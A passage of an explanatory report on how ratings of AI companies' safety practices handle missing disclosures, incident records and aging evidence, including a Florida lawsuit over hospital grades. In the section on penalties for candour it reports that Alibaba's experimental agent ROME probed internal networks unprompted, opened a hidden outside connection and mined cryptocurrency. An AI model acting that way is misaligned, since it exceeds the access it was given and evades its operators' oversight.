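In July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI 37% for supporting safety research. This means that, in his judgement, OpenAI was doing a bit over a third of what his criteria for that category require. The score doesn't measure how safe OpenAI is overall, and stricter criteria would have produced a lower figure for the same conduct. In an early rating of companies' written safety policies against a list of 42 practices, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. SaferAI later gave them 20% and 21%. Neither company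 had become several times less careful, but their documents and the checklist had both changed.

Removing the numbers would leave readers with a lot of text, and most would fall back on the ranking they already had in mind. It seems better to keep the numbers and be open about how rough they are. AI Lab Watch could put Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, which score from 1% to 5%, in one group labelled "almost nothing". SaferAI could rank both Anthropic and OpenAI "1–2".

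## Rating companies that disclose little

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows a particular safety practice. DeepSeek's documents don't mention any test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company may never have run one, or it may have run a good one and kept the results private. A rater can't distinguish these cases, and the way a rater scores missing evidence can change a company's score by tens of points.

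### Four ways to score a gap

Suppose a rating has ten equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. For one company, the rater finds evidence on six indicators and nothing on the other four. The six known scores average 60, so they add up to 360.

| Treatment of the four gaps | Calculation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 360 ÷ 10 | 36 |
| Fill them with other companies' average, here 30 | (360 + 4 × 30) ÷ 10 | 48 |
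| Ignore them | 360 ÷ 6 | 60 |
| Give the possible range | 360 ÷ 10 to (360 + 4 × 100) ÷ 10 | 36 to 76 |

Ignoring the gaps means assuming that the company does as well on the subjects it doesn't disclose as on those it does. That assumption is generous, and it rewards companies for hiding weaknesses. If one of the six known scores is a 10, the company can raise its overall score from 60 to 70 by no longer publishing that information. When gaps count as zero, withholding it lowers the overall score from 36 to 35. Counting gaps as zero therefore removes the reward for hiding a weakness, but the company gains only one point by disclosing it.

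Scoring undisclosed practices as zero also assumes the worst about the company. If all four were excellent, the right score would be 76, more than double the published one. Filling the gaps with competitors' average scores gives a less extreme result, but it credits the company for work its competitors did.

With the range, the rater doesn't have to guess. But a range 40 points wide will overlap with those of many competitors, so the rater may not be able to rank the company.

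### How the AI ratings treat gaps

In the Transparency Index, an undisclosed item scores zero, which is accurate because the index measures only disclosure. Wan and colleagues make an exception for companies that don't have the information. For example, a developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. It earns the point if it says so and names the provider. A developer can usually also earn the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it is clear about that contract. Other raters could copy this rule, since it distinguishes companies that are unable to disclose something from those that choose not to.

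SaferAI also gives 0% for anything a safety framework doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues concede that this may underrate a company that has strong internal practices but a framework that gives little detail. They argue that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable way to judge the document, but anyone who uses the score to judge the company's conduct is assuming that the company does nothing it hasn't written down.

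A company that publishes no framework at all escapes these zeros, because SaferAI leaves it unscored.

The AI Safety Index has no fixed rule for missing information, so each reviewer decides how to score it. For risk assessment, the reviewers found little of substance to assess at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four got an F, so missing information earned roughly zero credit.

The reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where there was little to evaluate but also no reported retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. Alibaba Cloud scored higher, with a D-, although the reviewers cited documented retaliation there against someone who had reported a sexual assault. Other governance evidence, such as legal structure, may explain the difference, but the published comments don't show how much the missing evidence affected the grades.

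### Why silence can be bad news

The main argument for scoring gaps in disclosure harshly comes from economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, if a seller discloses nothing about a product's quality, the quality is probably low.

Suppose the quality of companies' safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If outsiders assume that a silent company is average, at 50, every company above 50 will publish its figure to improve its reputation. The companies that remain silent are then all between 0 and 50, so outsiders should expect about 25 from them. Every company above 25 then has a reason to publish, which lowers the expectation to 12.5. This continues until only the worst companies have any reason to stay silent.

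The argument is strongest for good news that a company can publish easily and without revealing trade secrets, such as a strong whistleblowing policy. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta and Google DeepMind have not, but they shared details through the institute's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. They had something to show but didn't publish all of it without being asked. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when a rater has asked a company directly than when no one has asked.

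Some data from Wan and colleagues fit the theory that companies that decline to take part have less to show. They looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something to the public, such as model weights or a change log, so the team could find the evidence without the company's help. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the others averaged 3.5, so the companies that declined do seem to be less open in general.

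Companies that didn't write reports score only about half as high on the full index as those that did. The gap is much smaller on the six public indicators, which suggests that much of the full-index gap comes from facts that only the company could supply. Six indicators and thirteen companies are too few to estimate how much.

### Where the argument fails

A company with excellent security has a good reason not to publish exactly how it guards its model weights, because that information could help a thief. Google gave Wan and colleagues several similar reasons for not disclosing more, including that details about training data could help someone poison the data and that figures for computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its models.

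Security doesn't excuse every gap in disclosure, though. Eight of the thirteen companies disclosed enough about their protection against model theft to earn the point for it. They include Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing the level of detail they require poses little or no security risk. A rater can reasonably accept that a company won't publish the details of its defences and still expect a general description.

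The quality of a company's reasons for not disclosing information matters too. Anthropic wrote the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google's reasons are more useful because they refer to particular indicators, so an expert can judge whether each reason makes sense.

Companies may also stay silent because of legal risk. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and a published risk evaluation could help an injured customer sue. This kind of silence is more a sign of legal risk than of how the company behaves in other areas. A developer that won't list the books it trained on may still test carefully whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

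Laws meant to enforce safety promises can add to the problem by discouraging firm ones. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes fewer firm promises lowers its risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to hold companies accountable in this way. They are right about the purpose, but cautious company lawyers will still prefer to write that the company "may" do something rather than that it "will".

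A company may also disclose little because that is normal in its country. Wan and colleagues, who all work in the United States, warn that their indicators may assume a Western model of oversight and that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in other ways. Searches in English can miss documents in Chinese, so a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches.

xAI and Midjourney, both American, got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, largely because both missed most of the points. Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese, also match on 88, so their similarity may not reflect a national custom.

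### The penalty for candour

A rating that counts incidents can penalise the companies that report them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that used its Claude Code tool. The attackers tried to get into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report. The AI Safety Index now lists the campaign in Anthropic's incident record.

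Alibaba's entry has a similar origin. During a training run, an experimental agent called ROME began probing internal networks without being told to. It opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, but outsiders would probably never have learned of it if the company's researchers hadn't described it in a paper.

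DeepSeek's record comes from an outside security firm, Wiz, which found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held over a million entries, including users' conversations. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied. Outsiders can find an exposed database, but they are unlikely to notice an agent misbehaving inside a company's network. A company that publishes nothing will therefore probably have a record made up mostly of faults visible from outside.

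The penalty for disclosing incidents seems to have been fairly small in these two cases. Anthropic has the best grade for current harms, a B-, and the reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the problem. The reviewers could do this because they read how each company responded. A formula that took off points for every incident would have penalized both companies for publishing.

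Candid survey answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside tests finished only after broad internal use, so the institute recommended earlier evaluation. No other company disclosed its timing or received that recommendation, though some may follow the same practice.

Raters should judge an incident's harm and cause in the same way whoever revealed it, and give separate credit for prompt and detailed reporting. If they ignored incidents that companies reported themselves, a company could clear an incident from its record by reporting it. The evidence register should also note who revealed each incident, so that readers can see which companies' records consist mostly of their own reports.

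### How much a clean record is worth

A period without known incidents is some evidence of good safeguards, but weaker evidence when the company is secretive. Suppose a company has an incident in 10% of periods if its safeguards are adequate and in 40% if they are inadequate. Incidents become public 90% of the time at an open company and 30% of the time at a secretive one. A rater starts out 60% confident that each company's safeguards are adequate, then hears of no incidents at either.

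| | Open company | Secretive company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing nothing if safeguards are adequate | 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% | 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 97% |
| Chance of hearing nothing if safeguards are inadequate | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64% | 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% |
| Confidence that safeguards are adequate, before | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence that safeguards are adequate, after | 68% | 62% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in light of evidence. For the open company, the calculation is

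(0.6 × 0.91) ÷ (0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.64) = 0.546 ÷ 0.802 = 68%

For the secretive company, it is

(0.6 × 0.97) ÷ (0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.88) = 0.582 ÷ 0.934 = 62%

The rater would probably have heard nothing from the secretive company either way, so the quiet period barely changes the estimate. If the periods are independent, the secretive company needs four quiet periods in a row to reach 69%, about the level the open company reaches after one.

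The same figures show why comparing incident counts is risky. An open company with adequate safeguards will have a public incident in 9% of periods, and a secretive company with inadequate safeguards in 12%. The secretive company has four times as many incidents, but the two public records look similar. If only 20% of its incidents became public, its figure would fall to 8%, and its public record would look better than the open company's.

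Nobody knows what share of a company's incidents becomes public, but a rater can make a rough guess from whether the company has reported its own failures before, whether employees have a safe way to complain and how closely journalists follow it. For example, the lack of reported retaliation at Z.ai is weak evidence in its favour, because the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel there and a complaint would have few ways to reach the public.

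### The hospitals that skipped a survey

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates American hospitals, lost a court case over how it treated missing answers. It publishes safety grades from A to F twice a year, based on federal data and a voluntary survey. It previously used alternative measures to score hospitals that skipped the survey. In the autumn 2024 grades, it instead assigned low scores on four of its 32 measures to non-participating hospitals that had no recent data.

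Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare sued Leapfrog in April 2025 after getting Ds and Fs. According to Bloomberg Government's *Leapfrog Barred from Grading Five Florida Hospitals* (2026), Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled on 6 March 2026 that Leapfrog's grading method had "no scientific basis" and broke Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Healthcare Dive reported that he also found the change made it "almost impossible" for a hospital to pass without taking part.

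The judge objected to both the scores and Leapfrog's description of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals* reports that he found it deceptive to present the grades as a full and accurate picture of patient safety. He also found persuasive evidence that Leapfrog meant to pressure hospitals into taking part, to its own financial benefit. But he acknowledged that the trial had not settled whether the four scores meaningfully changed a hospital's grade.

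Leapfrog disputes much of this. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, told Fierce Healthcare that witnesses had described assigned scores as common practice among raters. *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* (Binder, 2026) calls the decision a threat to patient safety. Leapfrog says that in spring 2025 more than 400 hospitals skipped the survey and still earned better grades than the five that sued. That is hard to reconcile with "almost impossible", although the figure comes from one side of the lawsuit.

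After the ruling, Leapfrog gave no grade to about 450 non-participating hospitals in its spring 2026 report, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). This removed the disputed scores but left patients without a grade for those hospitals. Binder promised a new method for the autumn that would cover every hospital.

The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief with a federal appeals court on 10 September. The schedule in the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc., et al v. Leapfrog Group* (2026) allows a final brief until 18 December, so the court has probably not ruled yet. Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reports that news organisations are supporting Leapfrog because they fear the effects on free speech.

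Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog and Binder in November. The central allegation, according to Gay (2026), in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*, is that Leapfrog gave the lowest possible scores to hospitals that declined its survey, without data to support those scores. Mayer (2026), in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog, says misleading hospital safety grades influenced patients' care*, reports that the state also alleges Leapfrog falsely told patients its ratings were peer-reviewed.

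One trial judge's reading of a Florida law shows the danger of turning a missing answer into a safety score and presenting it as a measurement, though it doesn't settle what AI raters may do, especially with an appeal under way. A rater can avoid this danger by stating next to the grade how much of it comes from non-disclosure.

The AI Safety Index counts whether a company answers its survey as one of ten indicators under information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, not answering would directly affect less than 2% of the overall score. The indirect effect is larger, because a company that doesn't answer loses the chance to describe unpublished practices. xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

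Even so, the grading sheets include survey answers under Alibaba Cloud's name. The answers describe a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, an emergency drill and a round-the-clock duty roster. They probably belong to Z.ai, which did return the survey and which the institute praises for its incident response. If so, the reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for another company's work. Checking every survey entry against the list of companies that replied would catch this kind of mistake.

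### Sorting gaps by the cost of publishing

A rater can sort gaps by how much effort or risk it would take for the company to fill them. If publishing is easy and harmless, as with a whistleblowing policy or the name of a risk committee, the theory of silence applies well. The rater can fairly score such a gap as zero after asking the company directly and giving it time to reply. If publishing could help an attacker, the rater should leave the gap unscored and show the range of possible ratings.

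In the example with ten indicators, suppose two of the four gaps are easy for the company to fill and the other two concern security. If the rater scores the easy ones as zero, the range narrows to 36 to 56, half as wide as before. The rater could then publish "36 to 56, with evidence on six of ten indicators". Readers would see a poor result and how much of it depends on what the company hasn't shown.

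To apply this rule, a rater has to judge which secrets are legitimate, and companies will argue that all of theirs are. The rater should publish the list before asking for evidence, and require a specific reason for each item a company wants to withhold.

### Disclosure laws

New laws close some of the gaps in disclosure, but fewer than you would expect from their titles. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. Smaller developers can still legally publish no framework. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, which is more useful to a rater than an unexplained omission.

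SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These reports go to officials, so raters may never see the details. The reporting requirements could still reduce the penalty for candour over time, because a company gains less by hiding an incident from the public if it must tell the government anyway.

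Signatories to the EU's code of practice supply their safety frameworks to the AI Office, but the code only encourages them to consider making information public. Mistral has signed the full code, yet it scored 18 on the Transparency Index and has no public safety framework, so the AI Office could hold documents about Mistral that no rater has read.

The EU's AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores in later editions of their index and have matched their indicators to the EU's template for the summary.

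Legal duties also change what a rater can conclude from a company's silence. If the law requires a company to publish something and it doesn't, cost and custom are much weaker excuses, and a score of zero is easier to defend. But a company that publishes only what the law requires hasn't shown unusual openness.

### Independent auditors

An auditor can check a practice without making its details public, so audits are especially useful when a company has good reason not to disclose something. In the example, suppose an auditor examines the two security indicators and confirms that each deserves at least 50. The range then narrows from 36–56 to 46–56.

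Stelling and colleagues see outside verification as the only way for outsiders to tell good but undocumented practices from missing ones. SaferAI's rubric already gives credit for it on some indicators.

The AI Safety Index's panel welcomed the audits that Illinois's SB 315 will require, but warned that the law will matter only if the state enforces it rigorously and doesn't let the audits become a formality. An audit's quality depends heavily on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who spends a week reading a company's policies can confirm that they exist, but not that engineers follow them.

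Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make that difference visible. (Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI developers.) The lowest level is an audit of a system over a limited time. The highest involves continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

A rater could use these levels to decide how far an audit should narrow the range. A short audit might justify counting a practice as present, while an audit at a higher level could support a judgement about how well the practice works. The rater would need to know who paid the auditor, what the company let the auditor see and whether it could block publication. Without those details, a company could replace an unexplained gap in its disclosures with a favourable certificate that outsiders can't assess either.

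## Handling evidence and editions of different dates

Each piece of evidence, such as an audit, describes a company at a particular time. A company's grade can depend on a test from last month, a policy from two years ago and a survey answer from the spring. People may read the grade six months later, or compare it with one from an earlier edition that followed different rules.

### How old an edition is when it comes out

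The Future of Life Institute followed this calendar for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 April | Takes the leaderboard used to choose companies |
| 20 April | Sends the survey |
| 3 June | Stops collecting evidence and sends it to the reviewers |
| 7 July | Publishes the edition |

The results were in the news by early the next day, for instance in AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). By then the newest evidence was almost five weeks old and the leaderboard almost three months old.

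That is quick for nine companies and seven reviewers, but AI companies release models faster. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and also covers new models from xAI and Meta. OpenAI's survey answers were about GPT-5.5, so two days after publication they described an older model. By December, Gray Swan's tracker of model tests covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but the institute had not replaced its summer grades.

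According to a note on its web page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses evidence only up to 3 June. The report is less clear about this. Its introduction mentions government restrictions on GPT-5.6, which came after similar restrictions on an Anthropic model in June, so the text covers events that the grades probably don't reflect.

A cut-off date treats companies equally, because the rater stops collecting evidence about all of them on the same day. Without one, the rater would tend to keep adding evidence about whichever company was in the news. But a company that publishes a good policy just after the cut-off gets no credit until the next edition, and one with bad news can keep it out of its score for half a year by holding it back for a day. A rater can make such delays harder by choosing the exact date privately and announcing only the month.

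The Transparency Index took longer. Wan and colleagues selected each company's main model as of May 2025, and Stanford announced the results on 9 December. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI. Before the results came out, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1 in November, and xAI released Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November.

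Much of the delay came from steps that made the scores more accurate. Companies wrote their reports in May and June, the team scored them in July and August, and companies then replied to their draft scores until September. Companies could still add disclosures when they replied, so a score can cover a model from May but use information from September.

The age of the model matters little for indicators such as whistleblower protection, which apply to the whole company. It matters more for the indicator on the computing power behind the main model, because OpenAI could have disclosed that figure for GPT-5 without gaining a point. Wan and colleagues do mention one newer document in a footnote, an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations. They say OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic on this subject, but no indicator covers it.

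A rater can't always work faster, but it can easily print the model and date next to the score. A label like "OpenAI (o3, May 2025): 35" would stop most readers from thinking the score describes GPT-5.1.

### Three dates for each piece of evidence

Each entry in the evidence register needs to record when the event happened, when it became public and when the rater last checked it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and it described the campaign publicly in November. A rater whose edition closed in October would have been right to leave the campaign out, but someone who later saw only the September date would think the rater had missed it.

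The date of the last check is especially important when the rater has found nothing, because the developer could publish the missing document at any time. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, then published one in August. It is still correct to say that xAI released the model without a card, but "Grok 4 has no model card" was correct for about six weeks.

The rater needs to know when a policy took effect and when the company replaced it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the first version of SaferAI's study, assessed the frameworks available in October 2025. In a later version, Anthropic's score covers its May 2025 framework because the revised one came out in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. When xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, SaferAI rescored the affected indicators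 and then checked the other companies' scores for consistency.

Evidence borrowed from other sources also has its own dates. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, last updated in September 2025, and added newer research and companies missing from it. It was less careful with its summary of other ratings, which covers the Transparency Index only up to the May 2024 edition.

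### Which evidence ages

A safety test result applies only to the model that was tested. When the company replaces that model, the result no longer describes its product, although it still shows that someone ran the test. A result can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods. If a model resisted every known attack in January, the rater can't assume that it still does in June.

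A policy holds until the company replaces it, so a three-year-old whistleblowing policy may deserve as much credit as a new one. But some policies include deadlines, and whether the company meets them is new evidence. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits in its framework to an external audit every year. If a year passes without any sign of one, the rater should ask about it, even though the policy hasn't changed.

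Old survey answers are harder to handle. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the one in 2026. If the rater discards the old answers, xAI may lose credit for practices it still follows. But if old answers count indefinitely, a company can answer once in a good year and never reply again. The rater could reasonably keep an old answer for one more edition, dated and marked "not confirmed".

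An unrepaired failure doesn't become less relevant with age. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice two years ago and the company changed nothing, the risk is as large as it was then, or larger if more people now use the product. Once the company has repaired the fault and somebody has tested the repair, the old failure is weaker evidence of the current risk. The rater should therefore look for the repair, because they can't learn much from the failure's age alone.

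### Giving old evidence less weight

When a rater has several results for the same practice, one way to favour the newer ones is to use a half-life. This is the time after which a result counts half as much:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose a company has had three scores for how well it tests its models. The scores are 80, 60 and 40, and they are 18, 6 and 1 months old. With a half-life of six months, they count as follows:

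| Score | Age in months | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 | 0.125 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.500 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.891 | 35.6 |
| Total | | 1.516 | 75.6 |

The plain average is 60, but the weighted average is 75.6 ÷ 1.516, or about 50. The result depends on the half-life, which is a matter of judgement. A half-life of three months would give about 45, and twelve months about 54.

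The formula is useful for repeated measurements of the same thing, but risky for anything else. If the three scores were for testing, security and governance, the rater would give governance the most weight only because its evidence was the newest. Companies could then improve their scores by reissuing documents on their strongest subjects. A half-life would also help a company that left a failure unrepaired, because after two years the failure would count for a sixteenth of its original weight.

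The formula also doesn't show when a whole rating is out of date. If no new evidence arrives for a year, all three weights shrink by the same proportion, so the average stays at 50. Someone who saw only that 50 could not tell that the newest result behind it was 13 months old.

### Leaving the score alone and widening its range

Chess has a way to handle this. The statistician Mark Glickman designed the Glicko system, in which each player has a rating and a measure of how uncertain it is. A player who stops competing keeps the same rating, but the uncertainty grows:

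new uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + c² × time)

The constant c controls how fast the uncertainty in a player's rating grows. Glickman also caps this uncertainty, so that the rating of a player who has been away for years is never more uncertain than a newcomer's.

In the example, suppose each score had an uncertainty of 5 points when it was new, and c is 3 with time in months. The true value should usually lie within two uncertainties of the score:

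| Score | Age in months | Uncertainty now | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 | 13.7 | 53 to 100 |
| 60 | 6 | 8.9 | 42 to 78 |
| 40 | 1 | 5.8 | 28 to 52 |

A rater can combine the scores by weighting each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty. The result is again about 50, close to what the half-life gives. With this method, though, the range around 50 keeps widening when no new evidence arrives.

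A rater can estimate c from how much scores have moved in the past. Eight companies appear in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, and the square root of their average squared change is about 0.3 points on the index's scale. By December, half a year after the evidence closed, a rater could therefore reasonably add an uncertainty of about 0.3 to each summer score. This may be too much for the leaders, since the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each moved by less than 0.1. It is probably too little for companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, whose scores both fell by more than 0.5.

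Glickman's formula treats a rise and a fall as equally likely. That is reasonable for a chess player taking a break from competition, but perhaps not for AI companies. The four top-ranked companies have all weakened earlier promises to pause development, so an old score for such pledges is more likely to be too high than too low. A rater who sees such a trend should check the policy again, because a wider range around the old score would still be centred on the wrong value.

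### Expiry dates

Most people find an expiry date easier to understand than uncertainty that grows over time. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars for European buyers, marks its star ratings as expired after about six years. The stars remain visible, so a person buying a used car can still see how it scored when it was tested.

An expiry period of six years would be far too long for ratings of AI companies. A test result could expire when the company replaces the model, and a survey answer could expire after one further edition. If a rating comes out twice a year, a whole edition could expire after nine months, which would allow for a three-month delay. An expiry date would have been useful for AI Lab Watch, whose scores are still online more than a year after Stein-Perlman's last update.

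An expired entry shouldn't be scored as zero. The rater should check it again or, if that isn't possible, keep the old value and label it "expired". If expired entries were scored as zero, a company would lose points because the rater had run out of time or money.

### Why a score changes between editions

A company's score can change because the company acted differently, because outsiders learned something new, or because the rater changed the method. Readers usually assume the company acted differently, and ratings often encourage that assumption. The institute says its index shows how each company's practices develop because the indicators stay largely the same.

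The summer edition added two indicators, on incidents and military use, both in the current harms dimension, so grades in that dimension are the least comparable across editions. The evidence also changed between editions. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, and the missing answers may explain some of that drop.

The panel also gained a member, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. One new reviewer can change a grade even if everyone else repeats their earlier judgement. The institute could remove this effect by also calculating each change using only the grades from reviewers who served on both panels.

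### The Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 41

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) announced the fall under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), HAI's yearly survey of the field, includes the decline in a chapter that also reports a lack of standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

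A large part of the fall comes from which companies the team scored:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All fourteen companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine of them that the team scored again in 2025 | 49.2 |
| Those nine and four newcomers in 2025 | 40.7 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI are new in 2025 and average 21.5. Including them lowers the 2025 average by 8.5 points, about half of the fall since 2024, although nobody knows how they would have scored that year.

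Wan and colleagues also compare the nine companies directly, and give exact changes for eight of them. Those eight companies' scores fell by less than 6 points on average, but Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

Even these score changes reflect both company practices and the scoring method, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team derived 36 from old indicators and wrote 55 new ones. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Others became easier, since companies now had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them. The stricter changes may well have had more effect, but nobody can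 tell how much more from the published totals.

Mistral's score fell for more than one reason. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report, but in 2025 the team had to search for the information. The main model also changed from Mistral 7B to Mistral Medium 3, which the public couldn't download, so Mistral lost the point for open weights even though it was still releasing other models openly.

Some of the decline is real, however. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), but gave no figure for its newer one. Meta had described which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but published no similar description or technical report for Llama 4. These examples are better evidence than the average score because they compare the same company's answers to much the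 same question. They support the claim that several important companies have become less open, but not that openness fell by 17 points.

The average score rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but 2024 was the first year companies wrote their own reports. Much of the gain came from information they published because the team had asked for it. The companies did become more open, but the gain may not show much about how open they are when nobody asks.

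### SaferAI's change of scope

When SaferAI narrowed its ratings to safety frameworks after 2024, it also expanded its list of indicators. A 2025 press article, reposted on Longterm Wiki, reports that Anthropic's score then fell to 35% and Google DeepMind's to 20%.

Both companies publish a lot of safety research and long system cards, so SaferAI's decision to stop counting those documents could lower their scores more than most. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some companies would score higher if the documents still counted. The two companies' scores fell by about as much as one would expect from the new scope alone. But SaferAI also found that several leading companies had replaced firm promises with words such as "may" or "as appropriate", which would lower scores under either method. The published percentages don't show how much each cause contributed.

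Scoring two versions of a document with the same checklist rules out a change in scope as the cause of a change in score. SaferAI did this for xAI's frameworks of February and August 2025. In February, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in August it wrote only "we may notify". The August framework scored lower on the relevant indicators.

SaferAI now promises to keep its method fixed, which would make later editions much easier to compare with this one.

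### Scoring one edition under both sets of rules

A rater who has to change the method can measure the effect by scoring the old evidence again under the new rules. Here are invented scores for one company:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 evidence | 60 | 48 |
| 2026 evidence | 58 | 45 |

The published score fell from 60 to 45. The new rules alone would have taken 12 points off the 2025 score (top row). The company lost only 3 points under the new rules (right-hand column) and 2 under the old rules. The losses under the two sets of rules can differ because the new rules may cover a practice that got worse and that the old rules ignored.

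This doubles some of the work, so a small team could do it for half of the companies or for a random sample of indicators. It also requires the old evidence. Companies edit and delete web pages, so the rater should save a dated copy of every page when adding it to the register.

If the old evidence is gone, the rater can still compare the indicators that haven't changed. Wan and colleagues compared companies' answers on their nine unchanged indicators and found that the answers had become longer and more uniform, partly because the team had given companies an example answer for each indicator. Nine indicators are too few to represent the whole index, but a rater who planned ahead could keep 30 or 40 fixed.

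### Correcting past scores in the open

A restatement is an old score that the rater has recalculated because of an error or a new method. The old number should stay visible next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change. Overwriting it would cause trouble for anyone who had relied on it.

This has happened with ESG ratings. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), by Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner, compared copies of Refinitiv's ratings database that researchers had downloaded at different times. It found widespread changes to ratings for past years, enough to move companies between the better and worse groups. In the rewritten data, companies with higher ratings had also done better on the stock market, but the researchers found no such link in the original data. An investor who tested a strategy on the rewritten data could conclude that it would have made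 money, although nobody could have followed it at the time. The paper also found that the rewriting was continuing, so a single correction of method doesn't explain it.

AI ratings are much smaller, but their numbers also change between versions and sometimes conflict within one. The first version of SaferAI's study gives Anthropic 35%, and the later one 34%. The peer ceiling, the score a company would get by matching every company's best practice, fell from 52% to 51%. In the later version, G42 has 38% for governance in the tables and 42% in the discussion, while OpenAI has 35% and 39%. The higher figures are probably left over from an earlier draft. Wan and colleagues give Meta both 31 and 28 points, and Anthropic both 46 and 43. Here the higher figures must be the final ones, because only they fit the published average.

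None of these differences matters much for the ranking, but two people could quote different scores for the same company, each with a source. Version numbers and a short list of changes would show which score is newer and what changed.

New information about the past is a separate case. Suppose a company reveals in 2026 that it has had an independent risk committee since 2024. Its 2025 score fit the public evidence but was wrong about the company. Economic statisticians regularly face the same problem and revise growth figures for years after first publishing them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis archives the earlier versions so researchers can see what people knew when they made a decision.

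A rater of AI developers can do the same by publishing a "score as published" and a "score as now known". Readers can use the first to judge whether a company earned its reputation at the time, and the second to judge how its practices have developed. A rater who restates one company's score because the method changed should restate every company's score, or the old ranking will mix scores from two different methods.

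### Whether the standard should rise

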